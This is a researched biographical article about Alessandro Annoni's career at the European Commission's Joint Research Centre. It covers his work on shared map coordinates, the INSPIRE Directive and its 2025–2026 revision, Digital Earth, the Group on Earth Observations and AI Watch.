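# Alessandro Annoni's career at the Joint Research Centre: from European spatial data to AI Watch

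## Annoni's career and the posts he held

Alessandro Annoni is an Italian physicist and research manager who worked from 1997 to 2020 at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. Before that, he spent nearly two decades running companies in software and remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth's surface from satellites and aircraft. For most of his time at the JRC, he led its work on geographic data, including technical coordination of the INSPIRE Directive, the 2007 EU law that set up a European infrastructure for environmental map data. From 2016, he headed the Digital Economy Unit, which ran AI Watch, the Commission's service for monitoring artificial intelligence in Europe.

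### The Joint Research Centre and its units

The JRC dates from 1957 and is a directorate-general, or department, of the European Commission. *INSPIRE from the JRC point of view*, a set of slides by Cetl, Tóth and Smits from about 2012, puts its staff at around 2,890 and its yearly budget at around €330 million. Its headquarters are in Brussels, and Campolongo's *Digital transformation in Europe* lists research sites in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Annoni worked at the Italian site, in Ispra, north-west of Milan.

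The JRC supplies evidence and technical help to the departments that draft EU policy. Annoni (2005), in *Infrastructure for Spatial Information in Europe (INSPIRE)*, described its mission as support for "the conception, development, implementation and monitoring of EU policies", independent of private and national interests. The JRC is not independent of the Commission, of which it is a part, and the commissioners rather than its scientists decide what the Commission proposes.

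This is why JRC reports carry a standard notice. *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020) states that the scientific output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission", and that the Commission accepts no responsibility for what others do with it. Named scientists write JRC reports, often on questions that the commissioners have yet to settle, and without the notice a reader could easily mistake a finding for a policy announcement.

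Units are the JRC's working teams. Around 2012 Annoni's unit had two lines of work. One covered drafting the INSPIRE rules and researching how to make data from different countries mean the same thing. The other covered the EU's website for finding maps and help for the member states that had to apply the rules. A head of unit plans the unit's work, manages its scientists and represents it, but does not necessarily write what it publishes. Thirteen members of the Digital Economy Unit wrote the AI Watch report, for example, and Annoni appears only in the acknowledgements, where they thank him for "a key role in the setup and launch" of the service. A report from one of his units therefore cannot be taken, on its own, as a statement of his views.

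### What a spatial data infrastructure is

Suppose that a river rises in one country and floods towns in the next. A planner downstream needs ground heights, land cover and river channels for the whole basin, and half of them sit with agencies across the border. Craglia and Annoni (2006), in *INSPIRE*, listed five barriers to this kind of work, and the planner could meet them all:

- The upstream data may be missing, or two agencies may have surveyed the same bank twice.
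- Nobody may have recorded when the survey took place or how accurate it was.
- The two countries may use different coordinates or categories, so that the two maps do not fit together.
- Each country's search portal may cover only that country's own maps.
- An agency may charge a high fee, or may have no legal power to share.

A spatial data infrastructure is the set of standards, online services, agreements and institutions that lets people find, open and combine map data held by many bodies. The Joint Research Centre's definition includes technologies, data, policies, institutional arrangements and people. The technical aim is interoperability, meaning that data and computer services from different sources work together without anyone converting them by hand.

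Craglia and Annoni described two generations of national spatial data infrastructures. The first, usually under the national mapping agencies, concentrated on completing databases. The second, from around 2000, put more effort into partnerships with the people who use the data. They thought coordination mattered most, because without it a country could have good maps, good catalogues and a search portal but still have "no cohesive whole". Annoni spent much of his career on this kind of coordination.

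### The posts in order

The fullest account of Annoni's career is *Alessandro Annoni*, a biography by the International Society for Digital Earth, which he led as president from 2019 to 2025. It treats the years from 1997 to 2016 as a single period, so the table's dates for those years come from documents of the time. In the table, "by" marks a post whose starting date no document gives.

| Date | Post |
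|---|---|
| Year unknown | Degree in physics, University of Milan |
| 1979 to 1996 (one source) | Manager of companies in remote sensing, geographic data and software |
| 1997 | Joins the JRC; works in the AIS unit of its Space Applications Institute |
| By 1999 | Head of the GI & GIS Project, Space Applications Institute |
| By April 2005 | At the JRC's Institute for Environment and Sustainability |
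| By November 2006 | In the institute's Spatial Data Infrastructures Unit, which he headed (start of headship unknown) |
| By about 2012 | The unit becomes the Digital Earth and Reference Data Unit; he remains its head |
| 2016 | Head of the Digital Economy Unit |
| April 2020 | Leaves the JRC and retires |

Annoni's private-sector years are the least certain part of his career. The dates 1979 and 1996 come from an IT World Canada directory entry, which repeats an older biography and still lists him in a post he left in 2016. The dates are plausible because they fit the "almost two decades" in the European Geosciences Union's medal citation, *Ian McHarg Medal 2013 Alessandro Annoni*, and the roughly 40 years of working experience in the society's biography. None of these accounts names a company.

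### The CORINE land cover guide

Annoni's first notable JRC publication, in the year he arrived, was a technical guide to updating CORINE Land Cover, a European database of what covers the ground (Perdigão and Annoni, 1997). The JRC's Space Applications Institute and the European Environment Agency published it jointly.

CORINE Land Cover sorts Europe's surface into 44 classes under five headings: artificial surfaces, farmland, forests and semi-natural areas, wetlands, and water. At its standard scale of 1:100,000, the smallest unit on the map is 25 hectares, or about 35 football pitches. A unit may be uniform, like a lake, or a recognisable mixture, like a patchwork of small fields.

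Interpreters made the first version by laying transparent film over printed satellite images, tracing the boundaries by hand and then digitising the film. This method dated from 1985, when image-processing computers were very expensive. By 1997 prices had dropped, and Perdigão and Annoni moved the whole job onto the screen, where an interpreter could view an old image, a new image and the existing map together. The interpreter first corrected the geometry of the old images and the old map, since a misplaced boundary can look like a change on the ground. The interpreter then searched for real changes and redrew or recoded the affected units, and a final validation followed. For the first update, Perdigão and Annoni also wanted a validation beforehand, because the old method had introduced errors at several steps.

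Perdigão and Annoni did not think a computer could do this alone, because the CORINE classes do not correspond neatly to colours in a satellite image. For example, the image changes when a farmer replaces winter wheat with oilseed, even though the class stays the same. A park and a sports ground belong to different classes but may look much alike from above, so the interpreter has to judge from the surroundings. They also warned against "over-updating", by which they meant seeking more detail than satellite data can support, which raises the cost and may yield wrong results. They were also concerned about borders, because a wood that crosses a frontier needs the same code on both sides when national maps are joined.

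Work on the guide began well before Annoni joined the JRC. A firm called RSDE defined an updating system under a JRC contract in 1992. It supplied a prototype in 1993, gave technical assistance in 1994 and wrote an earlier technical guide in 1996. Its software, Co-Pilot, followed JRC specifications and produced all the examples in the 1997 guide. Four teams tried the prototype in 1994, on sites in the Netherlands, Andalusia, Luxembourg and Portugal. Each team worked on a quarter of a satellite scene and ran the method forwards, to update the map, and backwards, to reconstruct earlier land cover.

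Annoni may have come to the JRC from RSDE, but no biography connects him with the firm, and the guide gives only his JRC address. The contracts fall in his private-sector years, and the work is of the kind his companies did.

### From map data to the digital economy

The proceedings of a 1999 workshop on map coordinates list Annoni as head of the Joint Research Centre's GI & GIS (geographic information and geographic information systems) Project, whose task was to help national data work together. He wrote in his editorial for the volume that combining such data at European level was a "complex, tedious and sometimes impossible task".

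The work then moved to another part of the JRC. A 2002 entry in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, lists the Institute for Environment and Sustainability as the proposed technical coordinator of a European spatial data infrastructure for the environment. Annoni gave that institute as his address in April 2005, and in November 2006 he and Craglia gave its Spatial Data Infrastructures Unit as their affiliation on their paper. The International Society for Digital Earth's *ISDE 20th Anniversary* lists him as head of the spatial data and Digital Earth units from 1997 to 2016. The documents of the 1990s do not support this for the early years, when he worked in the AIS unit and then led a project.

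The SDI Unit and the Digital Earth and Reference Data Unit were the same team. *A European Perspective on Digital Earth* (Annoni, June 2010) still used the old name, but about two years later Cetl and colleagues called the Digital Earth and Reference Data Unit the "former SDI Unit". In 2013, the European Geosciences Union described the unit as the largest in Europe working on spatial data infrastructure.

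Joining the Digital Economy Unit in 2016 changed the subject of his work more than any earlier move. The unit studied the economic and social effects of digital technology, including those of the growing number of objects connected to the internet. His work still involved location data. In a report on reusable tools for such data, the Joint Research Centre named the unit as coordinator of a European Union Location Framework. According to an earlier version of his biography at the International Society for Digital Earth, the unit was in charge of both INSPIRE's technical coordination and AI Watch.

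Annoni seems to have retired around April 2020. The society's earlier biography says he was at the JRC until that month, and he still signed as head of the unit in *AI Watch*, a talk at Ispra on 8 November 2019 (Annoni, 2019). Desruelle and colleagues, writing after the Commission's White Paper on AI of 19 February 2020, thanked him as "our former Head of Unit", which is consistent with an April retirement.

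### Craglia and Nativi

Max Craglia, listed as Massimo in some publications, worked with Annoni repeatedly. He belonged to the Spatial Data Infrastructures Unit in 2006 and wrote with Annoni on the design of INSPIRE, first for a conference in 2005 and then in the paper on barriers and coordination. By 2020 he was in the Digital Economy Unit and had co-written the AI Watch report. Like Annoni, he had moved from spatial data to AI.

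Stefano Nativi specialises in getting different data systems to exchange information. According to the European Geosciences Union's *Ian McHarg Medal 2019 Stefano Nativi*, he was then the JRC's Big Data Lead Scientist and had led all or part of more than 15 international research projects. He also co-edited two widely used standards: NetCDF, a file format for scientific measurements, and GML, a language for describing geographic features. He too moved into AI. He edited *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* (2020), the report of an internal workshop held in July 2019, and was another co-author of the AI Watch report.

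### Awards

Annoni received the European Geosciences Union's Ian McHarg Medal in 2013 for helping to advance the use of information technology in managing geospatial data and for promoting the openness of those data. The union also credited him with seeing earlier than most that Europe needed a binding law, as well as better technology, to get countries to build shared systems. In 2016 the International Society for Digital Earth gave him its Science and Technology Contribution Award for advancing Digital Earth, the idea of a digital model of the planet that people can explore.

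Annoni received the Lifetime Achievement Award at the Geospatial World Awards on 6 October 2020, some months after he retired. Geospatial Media and Communications' *Geospatial World Awards 2020 goes digital* (2020) cites his "pivotal role in the development and proliferation of spatial sciences in Europe". The rest of the citation repeats the one for his 2013 medal almost word for word, so it adds little as a separate judgement of his work.

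Yan (2025) reported in *Digital Earth symposium opens in Chongqing with focus on SDGs* that the International Society for Digital Earth made Annoni a Fellow at a symposium in Chongqing in April 2025, together with the Chinese academician Li Deren. The fellowship was for "transformative contributions", according to a press release in the Global Times. That year the society also awarded him its Digital Earth Medal for his part in its governance, organisation and leadership. It reserves this medal for long-serving members of its council. Both honours came from an organisation that Annoni had led as president until 2025. No awarding body mentioned AI Watch or the digital economy among its reasons.

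## Shared map coordinates and the INSPIRE Directive

Around 2000, Europe's national maps did not fit together because they used different coordinate systems. In *Map Projections for Europe*, Annoni, Luzet and colleagues (2001) counted five types of reference ellipsoid and eight types of map projection in use across 37 countries. One of Annoni's early tasks at the JRC was to get experts to agree on a common set. The INSPIRE Directive of 2007 later provided a legal basis for the wider aim of making map data compatible. In 2026, the EU's legislators were negotiating over how much of that law to keep.

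### Why national maps did not fit

The Earth's surface is irregular, so surveyors calculate positions on an ellipsoid, a smooth ball slightly flattened like the Earth. Countries traditionally chose the ellipsoid that best matched the ground within their own borders. The ellipsoid's size, position and orientation make up a datum. Without a datum, a latitude and longitude are ambiguous, because the same pair of numbers can refer to different places in two countries' systems.

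A map projection is a formula that turns positions on the ellipsoid into positions on a flat sheet, usually in metres east and north of an origin. Here too, countries chose projections that kept distortion low on their own territory.

Some of these differences are easy to remove. Within one datum, a computer can convert between projections with any precision required. Converting between datums is harder because the formulas rest on measurements. The Joint Research Centre's 1999 workshop proceedings give typical accuracies from 10 centimetres to 100 metres. Many formulas were available only inside the organisations that used them, and users elsewhere made up their own.

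In 1997, the statistical offices of Finland and Sweden compared how their countries' populations were spread. Each office had its figures on a regular grid, but the Finnish grid used a datum from 1909 and the Swedish one an ellipsoid from 1841. The staff had to do laborious recalculations to make the squares meet along the land border.

The Commission also had trouble with its own data. Torbiörn Carlquist of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, told the 1999 workshop that its geographic database treated the Earth as a sphere, which could cause distortions of up to 1,500 metres. That is 1.5 millimetres on a map at 1:1,000,000, which few readers would notice, but 1.5 centimetres at 1:100,000, the scale of CORINE Land Cover.

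Countries also measured height from different reference levels. Annoni asked the workshop how anyone could model a sea flood across a border if the two countries measured sea level differently.

### Agreement on ETRS89 in 1999

The JRC and MEGRIN, a group of national mapping agencies, held the workshop at Marne-la-Vallée, near Paris, on 29 and 30 November 1999. About 20 people attended, including specialists in measuring the Earth, Commission officials, and representatives of the air-traffic organisation Eurocontrol and the oil company BP Amoco. They easily agreed to recommend ETRS89, the European Terrestrial Reference System 1989.

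ETRS89 accounts for the movement of the European plate, which older national systems did not need to do. Most of Europe drifts by about 3 centimetres a year relative to the global reference system, so the global coordinates of a fixed object, such as a church tower, change every year. ETRS89 matched the global system in 1989 and has moved with the plate since. By the time of the workshop, the two systems were roughly 30 centimetres apart, but scientists monitor the shift and can convert between them to within about a centimetre in most places. Greece and Turkey are exceptions because they move differently from the rest of the plate.

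The system was also ready for use. A network of permanent GPS stations already supported it, and some member states had written it into law.

Agreement was probably easier because the workshop asked the mapping agencies only to publish formulas for converting between their own coordinates and ETRS89, accurate to one or two metres. National systems would carry on alongside ETRS89 "for many years to come", while the Commission would use ETRS89 for its own data and require it in its contracts.

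Annoni took the same position in his editorial. He thought it unrealistic to require countries to convert all their existing data, even in the medium term, but he suggested that the Commission could require ETRS89 for new data and updates. This spared the agencies a large expense but left most of Europe's data in the old coordinates for years, so anyone combining maps had to rely on the published formulas.

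In a paper for the same workshop, marked as his own opinion, Annoni distinguished harmonisation from interoperability. Harmonisation meant common guidelines, such as the same categories and the same smallest mapped unit, or at least tools for conversion. He considered it the minimum for comparing results between countries. Interoperability also included a common reference system, and he thought any cross-border application needed it. For instance, two countries could compare their flood losses using harmonised categories, but they would need the same system of coordinates and heights to model a flood that crossed their border.

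### Disagreement over projections in 2000

A second workshop, held at Marne-la-Vallée on 14 and 15 December 2000, covered map projections, which the 1999 workshop had left for later. This time the participants struggled. Annoni explained in his foreword to the report that one reference system can serve almost any scale and purpose, whereas the right projection depends on both.

Annoni and three colleagues had listed the Commission's conflicting needs. A survey of land use needed positions accurate to between 1 and 2.5 metres. A fisheries system worked at a scale of 1:20,000,000. Statisticians wanted grids whose squares all had the same area, with sides of 1 to 50 kilometres, while topographic mapping needed correct angles and shapes.

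No flat map can keep areas, shapes and distances all correct. The Mercator projection, familiar from wall maps, greatly enlarges areas far from the equator. On a globe of radius R, the circle of latitude φ is 2πR cos φ long. Mercator draws every such circle as long as the equator, so it stretches east–west distances by 1/cos φ. To keep angles correct, it stretches north–south distances by the same factor, so areas grow by 1/cos² φ.

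At 60°N, near Finland's south coast, cos φ is 0.5 and areas come out 4 times too large. At 38°N, in Sicily, cos φ is about 0.79 and areas come out about 1.6 times too large. If each place had 1,000 square kilometres of forest, someone measuring on the map would find 4,000 in Finland and about 1,600 in Sicily, and would conclude that Finland had two and a half times as much. A single correction for Finland would not fix this, because the error keeps growing towards the north.

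The workshop therefore recommended three projections, all based on ETRS89:

- **Lambert azimuthal equal-area**, for statistics. It maps the globe onto a plane around a central point and keeps areas correct, at the price of distorted shapes towards the edges.
- **Lambert conformal conic**, for maps of Europe at 1:500,000 or smaller scales. It maps the globe onto a cone and keeps local angles correct, so that small features keep their shape.
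- **Transverse Mercator**, for more detailed maps. It wraps a cylinder around the globe along a north–south line. Distortion grows with distance from that line, so mapmakers divide Europe into narrow zones and give each its own line.

It also recommended a common system for heights, which had not been ready in 1999.

The participants did not settle the details in two days. Annoni sat on a small editing committee with Claude Luzet and Iain Greenway, and experts from the mapping agencies and the European geodetic commission worked on the definitions for another year. Annoni and colleagues reported that some of the remaining options were nearly equivalent, and that the choice between them was based on existing practice and the preferences of the Commission's departments. The participants expected conversion to be expensive but thought the benefits would outweigh the initial cost.

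These were still only recommendations that the mapping agencies use the European systems "wherever possible" or else publish the conversion formulas.

### From recommendations to a directive

Annoni and his three colleagues also gave a reason for going beyond coordinates. EU policies on water, farming, transport and nature increasingly affected the same places, and officials needed detailed local data to see how the policies interacted. If each department gathered its own data, several would pay for the same survey. Annoni and his colleagues favoured leaving data with the bodies that could most easily collect and update them, and linking those bodies. This would only work if everyone had access to the data, and they presented INSPIRE, then a new initiative of the Commission's environment department, as the way to achieve this.

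The argument fits the barriers that Craglia and Annoni listed in their 2006 paper on INSPIRE. Common coordinates remove one of those barriers, but they do not help when an agency charges too much or has no legal power to share its data. A law is the more obvious remedy for those problems.

The Commission launched the initiative in 2001 and proposed a directive in 2004. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, adopted it on 14 March 2007. It covers 34 themes of environmental map data held by or for public authorities, and builds on the infrastructures that member states already run. Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating text on the directive's revision, goes through the existing duties article by article. In brief, member states must:

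- describe their data sets in metadata, so that others can find them and understand what they contain;
- make the data interoperable, which includes publishing the codes and classifications that others need and keeping a feature consistent where it crosses a border;
- run online network services through which people can search for, view, download and transform data;
- share data between public authorities, including those of other countries;
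- monitor their progress and report on it to the Commission.

The directive left the technical detail to Implementing Rules, which the JRC had begun preparing before the law passed. GIM International's *JRC and INSPIRE Interoperability*, an article from that period, describes an open call in 2005 that invited groups with an interest in map data to propose experts and reference material. The JRC was the overall technical coordinator, responsible for the draft rules on metadata, data specifications, network services and the technical side of monitoring. It also worked with the international bodies that set standards for geographic data. It was not responsible for the rules on data sharing, which are more a legal matter than a technical one.

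Annoni led the JRC's side of this work, outside experts contributed to the drafts, and the Commission adopted the final versions. The regulation on network services came in October 2009, one on giving EU institutions access to national data in March 2010, and Regulation 1089/2010, on interoperability, in November 2010. Regulation 1089/2010 took up 92 pages of the EU's Official Journal, compared with 14 for the directive.

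### What the evaluations found

The Commission evaluated the directive in 2016 and 2022. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) summarises the later evaluation, which was favourable about the directive's effect on institutions. The evaluation found that INSPIRE had helped make data sharing the norm, opened up data that public bodies had kept to themselves, and built up expertise at EU level. Other laws also depend on the directive, and the Commission named six that refer to it, including those on farm payments, air quality and the restoration of nature.

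The evaluators were more critical of the technical rules. They considered the framework too detailed and too closely tied to particular technologies. Interoperability was the most expensive part, yet even data that met the rules often needed more work before anyone could use them across borders. Some of the online services had few users.

The evaluators noted in the directive's defence that national governments bore most of the cost and users very little. The cost-benefit analyses that some countries had carried out matched what the Commission had expected before the law existed, but they don't show whether the same was true in the other countries.

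The cost is very uncertain, with the European Commission's estimate ranging from about €5 million to €49 million a year across all 27 member states. The Commission expected its proposed simplification to save 24% to 64%, or about €6.4 million to €17 million a year. The lower percentage came from participants in a workshop on the plan, and the higher one from a scenario in which INSPIRE fully matched the EU's general open-data law. Both amounts imply a present cost of about €26.5 million, near the middle of the range. If the true cost is near the low end, the savings could be several times smaller than the Commission expects, and if it is near the high end, they could be nearly twice as large.

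In a public consultation in early 2025, 227 people and organisations answered the questions about simplifying INSPIRE. Most supported bringing it under the same governance as the EU's other data laws. The Commission also asked whether INSPIRE would still be worth having as a separate law once it matched the open-data rules. Of those who answered, 91 saw value in a separate law, 62 saw little or none, and 35 were unsure.

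### The proposal to cut the directive back

On 10 December 2025, the Commission proposed deleting much of the directive, arguing that newer laws already served the same purpose. The Open Data Directive of 2019 makes public data open for reuse by default, and a 2023 regulation on especially valuable data sets covers 33 of INSPIRE's 34 themes. The JRC, which Annoni had left more than five years earlier, supplied analysis of how countries had applied INSPIRE and how it might develop. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes narrow and saw no relevant alternatives to compare.

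Several bodies thought the cuts went too far. In a draft opinion for its *Avis du Conseil national de l’information géolocalisée* (2026), the French national council for geographic information (CNIG) recommended simplifying the articles on interoperability and network services rather than deleting them all. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's legislators, welcomed the revision in its opinion *GreenData4All* but asked them to preserve a harmonised infrastructure. EurEau (2026), which represents Europe's water services, instead wanted governments to keep data on critical infrastructure from the public unless the data had no bearing on security.

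Member states agreed their position on 24 June 2026, and it restored part of what the Commission wanted to remove.

| Duty | Commission, December 2025 | Council, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Keep | Keep, with more on formats and means of access |
| Interoperability | Delete the technical requirements | Keep a short set of minimum requirements |
| Network services | Delete the detailed requirements | Require ways to search, view and download data |
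| Sharing between authorities | Delete | Keep in a simpler form |
| Reporting under INSPIRE | Delete | Delete |
| Separate INSPIRE geoportal, run by the Commission | Delete | Delete |

The Council has the better argument on interoperability. Open-data law can make a data set free and easy to download, but its coordinates may still not match those in a neighbouring country's data. In 1997 the Finnish and Swedish statisticians already had each other's figures but lacked a common grid. The Commission expected lighter, voluntary standards to meet this need at lower cost, and the evaluation's criticism of rigid rules gives that view some support.

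The Council of the EU's text would require "the use of common coordinate reference systems", the principle the 1999 workshop had recommended, but it does not name ETRS89 or any projection. The Council also agreed that Regulation 1089/2010 should be repealed, and would have the Commission publish non-binding guidance on which standards to use.

Parliament moved in a similar direction. *Omnibus VIII* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that the environment committee voted 58 to 9, with 3 abstentions, on 10 September to keep simplified provisions on interoperability, data sharing and network services. The full Parliament adopted the committee's report in early October (EPRS, *Plenary round-up*, 2026).

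Parliament and the Council then began negotiating a common text. They were still negotiating in late November 2026, according to BILL's *Simplification of certain requirements for spatial information infrastructure in the Union (INSPIRE)*, an entry in an automated tracker of EU legislation. The EU institutions have given themselves until the end of 2027 to finish all their current simplification packages, according to Politis' *Council of EU Reaches Common Position on Simplifying Environmental Rules* (2026). The 2007 directive remains in force until a new text takes effect.

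## Digital Earth and international work on Earth observation data

Digital Earth is the idea of a digital model of the planet on which anyone could explore what people know about a place. US Vice-President Al Gore set it out in a 1998 speech, and Annoni helped to revise it in papers published between 2008 and 2023. From 2006 he also held technical posts in the Group on Earth Observations (GEO), an intergovernmental partnership that links observation systems around the world. Unlike INSPIRE, which was backed by EU law, GEO and Digital Earth relied on voluntary participation.

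### Gore's speech and the first virtual globes

Gore had used the term "Digital Earth" in a 1992 book on the environment. Esri's *Vice President Gore Discusses the Digital Earth* quotes his 1998 speech, in which he described "a multiresolution, three-dimensional representation of the planet" to which people could attach vast amounts of data. *Defining a Digital Earth System* (Grossner, Goodchild and Clarke, 2008) lists the features Gore described in the speech. Users would zoom in to details one metre across, travel back to the age of the dinosaurs, run forecasts, add their own data and tour the Louvre. Museum visitors would do this with a headset and a data glove.

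The volume of data alone was a problem in 1998. At a meeting in 2008, the geographer Michael Goodchild estimated that one byte for each square metre of the Earth's surface, which covers about 510 million square kilometres, comes to roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He said that downloading this much data at one megabit per second would take more than 100 years, and that looking at every pixel once would fill a working life of 50 years, according to an account published by IDEE, Spain's spatial data infrastructure.

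From 1998 to 2001, NASA chaired a US government programme to pursue Gore's idea. The programme helped develop a widely accepted standard for delivering maps over the web, but its trial applications for museums, classrooms and journalists had no direct funding and had stalled by late 2001. Companies then made most of the visible progress. Google bought Keyhole, the maker of a virtual globe, in 2004 and released Google Earth in June 2005.

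Gore's description of Digital Earth covered what people should be able to see and do, while a spatial data infrastructure supplies the data. A planner working on a river that floods across a border needs the infrastructure. A resident of the flooded town would have more use for Digital Earth, which would rely on the planner's data to let her find the river on a globe, go back to the last flood and see what a model predicts for the next one.

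### The 2008 position paper

By 2008, virtual globes had hundreds of millions of users. That June, the JRC and the Vespucci Initiative, a forum for geographic information science, held a meeting subtitled "Game over?", because Google Earth might have left researchers with nothing to do. The participants thought much work remained. In *Next-Generation Digital Earth*, Craglia, Goodchild and colleagues (2008) argued that commercial globes displayed the Earth without helping people understand how or why it was changing, and generally gave no access to the underlying data. Annoni was the third of eleven authors, who also included Ed Parsons of Google.

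They compared four developments, including GEO's planned Global Earth Observation System of Systems (GEOSS), and thought that none could achieve Gore's vision alone.

| Development | Led by | Main users | What drives adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial data infrastructures | Public bodies | Public-sector analysts | Law, in many cases |
| Virtual globes, such as Google Earth | Companies | General public | The market and voluntary use |
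| GEOSS | Public bodies | Scientists | Voluntary agreement with political support |
| Volunteered data, such as OpenStreetMap | Individuals and groups | Society at large | Voluntary effort |

Craglia and colleagues proposed several connected Digital Earths instead of one. A public version might invite people to send in observations, while a scientific version would show only rigorously obtained results. Both would draw on the same distributed data.

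They also thought that public infrastructures could learn from Google. An infrastructure like INSPIRE leaves its catalogues with many organisations, and searching them all takes time. Google gathers the descriptions into a central index and searches that. But a government that did this might face objections over sovereignty and privacy that a company would not.

Their ten research priorities ranged from data-sharing policy to the geometry of the globe. A computer has to divide the Earth's curved surface into tiles before it can store or analyse images of the planet. Each virtual globe had its own tiling scheme, designed for quick display, and nobody yet knew which scheme would best support large simulations of the Earth.

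### Plans for 2020

Annoni was also one of 17 people who wrote two papers following a workshop in Beijing in March 2011. *Next-generation digital earth* (Goodchild, Guo and colleagues, 2012) compared the virtual globes with Gore's vision and found that they still fell short. *Digital Earth 2020* (Craglia, de Bie and colleagues, 2011) described what a better version might look like by the end of the decade.

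The main addition was live data from sensors and the public. In one scene imagined for 2020, farmers combine local forecasts with soil sensors and halve their pesticide use. In another, rescuers know where people are at each hour of the day, instead of relying on a census taken every ten years. About 3 trillion things were forecast to be online, including tagged goods and livestock. Twelve years after that forecast, Annoni and his co-authors wrote of billions of connected sensors, a much narrower category than the forecast had counted.

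The JRC tested the idea of citizens as sensors. Craglia's slides *INSPIRE and Multi-Disciplinary Interoperability*, from about 2013, describe a project that collected more than 20 million tweets and 1 million Flickr images to look for forest fires in the south of France. The researchers detected 80% of the fires by grouping the messages by place and time. The slides give no false alarm rate, which could have been considerable. A search for fires near Athens, Greece, also returned an advertisement for "Sure-Fire" drug rehabilitation in Athens, Ohio.

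*Digital Earth 2020* also covered the dangers of widespread tracking. In its imagined future, criminals and soldiers carry tags under their skin, and parents argue over tagging small children. The paper called for a code of ethics and cited earlier critics of Digital Earth, including Curry, who had argued in 2000 that a global view could leave less room for local voices and needs.

### GEO and the problem of many standards

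The Group on Earth Observations (GEO) began its ten-year plan for the Global Earth Observation System of Systems (GEOSS) in 2005. GEO aimed to link existing networks, such as weather stations, satellites and ocean buoys, for nine purposes, including health, farming and disaster response. It had 73 member nations in 2008 and 84 by 2011.

Annoni co-chaired GEO's Architecture and Data Committee in 2006 and later its Infrastructure Implementation Board, according to his current profile at the International Society for Digital Earth. An earlier profile instead lists him as a member of GEO's Program Board after the committee. He may have served on both boards, but the profiles don't give dates for either.

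INSPIRE, which could supply much of Europe's part of GEOSS, works by federation. All participants agree on one set of standards, and each either adopts them or converts its data to match. Craglia thought this worked for INSPIRE because INSPIRE had the force of law, but that GEO, a voluntary global partnership, could not get everyone to agree on one set of standards. Oceanographers, geologists and ecologists had their own formats and vocabularies, and GEO could not order them to change.

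Either the data providers must therefore translate their data into every user group's format, or the users must translate from every provider's format. With ten formats on each side, there could be as many as 100 conversions to write.

Craglia favoured brokering, in which software in the middle translates between formats. The broker needs one connection for each format on either side, which makes 20 in this example, and both sides can carry on as before. Nativi (2014), in *Interconnecting Multidisciplinary Data Infrastructures*, likewise argued that federation had proved complicated for global projects such as GEOSS and made it harder for providers to join. Brokering moves much of the work to whoever runs the broker, who must maintain every connection as the formats change.

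Datasets in the same format can still define their terms differently. Suppose one agency counts land as forest when trees cover a tenth of it, and another only when they cover a third. A broker can convert both maps to the same file format, but a scientist who adds up the forest areas will still get a meaningless total.

Annoni discussed this subject in his medal lecture to the European Geosciences Union on 10 April 2013. The abstract, *Multi-disciplinary interoperability challenges (Ian McHarg Medal Lecture)* (Annoni, 2013), defined interoperability as "the ability to exchange information and to use it". By that definition, the two forest maps are not interoperable, because the scientist can exchange them but cannot use them together. He thought that working solutions were still lacking, partly because people had not agreed on a definition that covered all the difficulties. Linking several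 sciences was harder still, since each might already have its own solution, and those solutions would need to work together.

In 1999 Annoni treated a common reference system as part of interoperability. His 2013 definition does not require one, so it suits GEO better. The abstract does not include the solutions he proposed, so it is unclear whether he shared Craglia's preference for brokering.

### President of the International Society for Digital Earth

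The International Society for Digital Earth (ISDE) dates from 2006 and grew out of a symposium that the Chinese Academy of Sciences held in Beijing in 1999. Annoni became its president in 2019, while still heading the Digital Economy Unit, and served until 2025.

In 2019 the society held a symposium in Florence, issued a declaration on Digital Earth there, and joined a group of geospatial societies that works with the United Nations. It also published the *Manual of Digital Earth* with Springer. Annoni edited the book with Goodchild and Huadong Guo, a former president of the society. Its 26 free chapters, by more than 100 authors from 18 countries, cover the theory, methods and systems of the field, as well as ethics and economic value. Readers downloaded it nearly a million times in its first three years.

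In February 2020 the society asked 314 people whether the Digital Earth vision had been achieved. Of these, 20% said yes, 78% partially and 2% not at all. That July, about 20 specialists met online to draft a vision for 2030, but they thought it was too early for a new one and recommended carrying out the plans for 2020 first.

The society later held a workshop on data governance and AI ethics, started a youth forum and began a series of international lectures, which Annoni opened in November 2022. By then it had held twelve symposia and nine summits in 14 countries, according to the Group on Earth Observations' *International Society for Digital Earth*.

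### The 2023 article, digital twins and AI

The July 2020 workshop led to a long article, *Digital earth* (Annoni, Nativi and colleagues, 2023). It concluded that technology had made nearly everything in Gore's speech achievable, although some of it still needed refinement, and that money and organisation were now the larger obstacles. Dedicated public funding had dwindled after the early US programme, and projects such as Digital Earth Africa and Digital Earth Australia had developed without links to each other. Annoni and his colleagues also thought the society lacked the resources to reach everyone it hoped to involve.

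The article also criticises the kind of infrastructure Annoni had helped to build. INSPIRE's users find a data set, download it and work on it locally. Annoni and his colleagues credited this approach with encouraging common standards, but thought it poorly suited to the volume of data people now produced. They wanted users to run their analyses where the data were stored, and to share the results as well as the raw observations.

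In the 2020 survey, some people had described Digital Earth as the ultimate digital twin. A digital twin is a computer model kept synchronized with the thing it represents. The article distinguishes three kinds of model by how data move between the model and the real object. With a digital model of a reservoir, for example, someone enters the water level by hand. A digital shadow receives the level automatically from a gauge. A digital twin also sends data back automatically, perhaps to open a sluice gate.

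A twin of the Earth would have difficulty meeting this definition, because nobody can control a sea like the Mediterranean. The article also gives a looser definition by Nativi and Craglia, under which a twin learns from incoming data and changes as its physical counterpart changes. A model of the sea could meet that definition. Annoni and colleagues expected twins of particular places, such as the Po river basin, well before a twin of the whole planet.

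Connected sensors were part of the discussion from 2008, but AI came later. The 2008 paper does not discuss AI, and *Digital Earth 2020* mentions only "advanced pattern recognition algorithms". By 2023, Annoni and colleagues thought that machine learning was necessary to extract useful information from so much data, and that the latest wave of interest in AI "may be here to stay".

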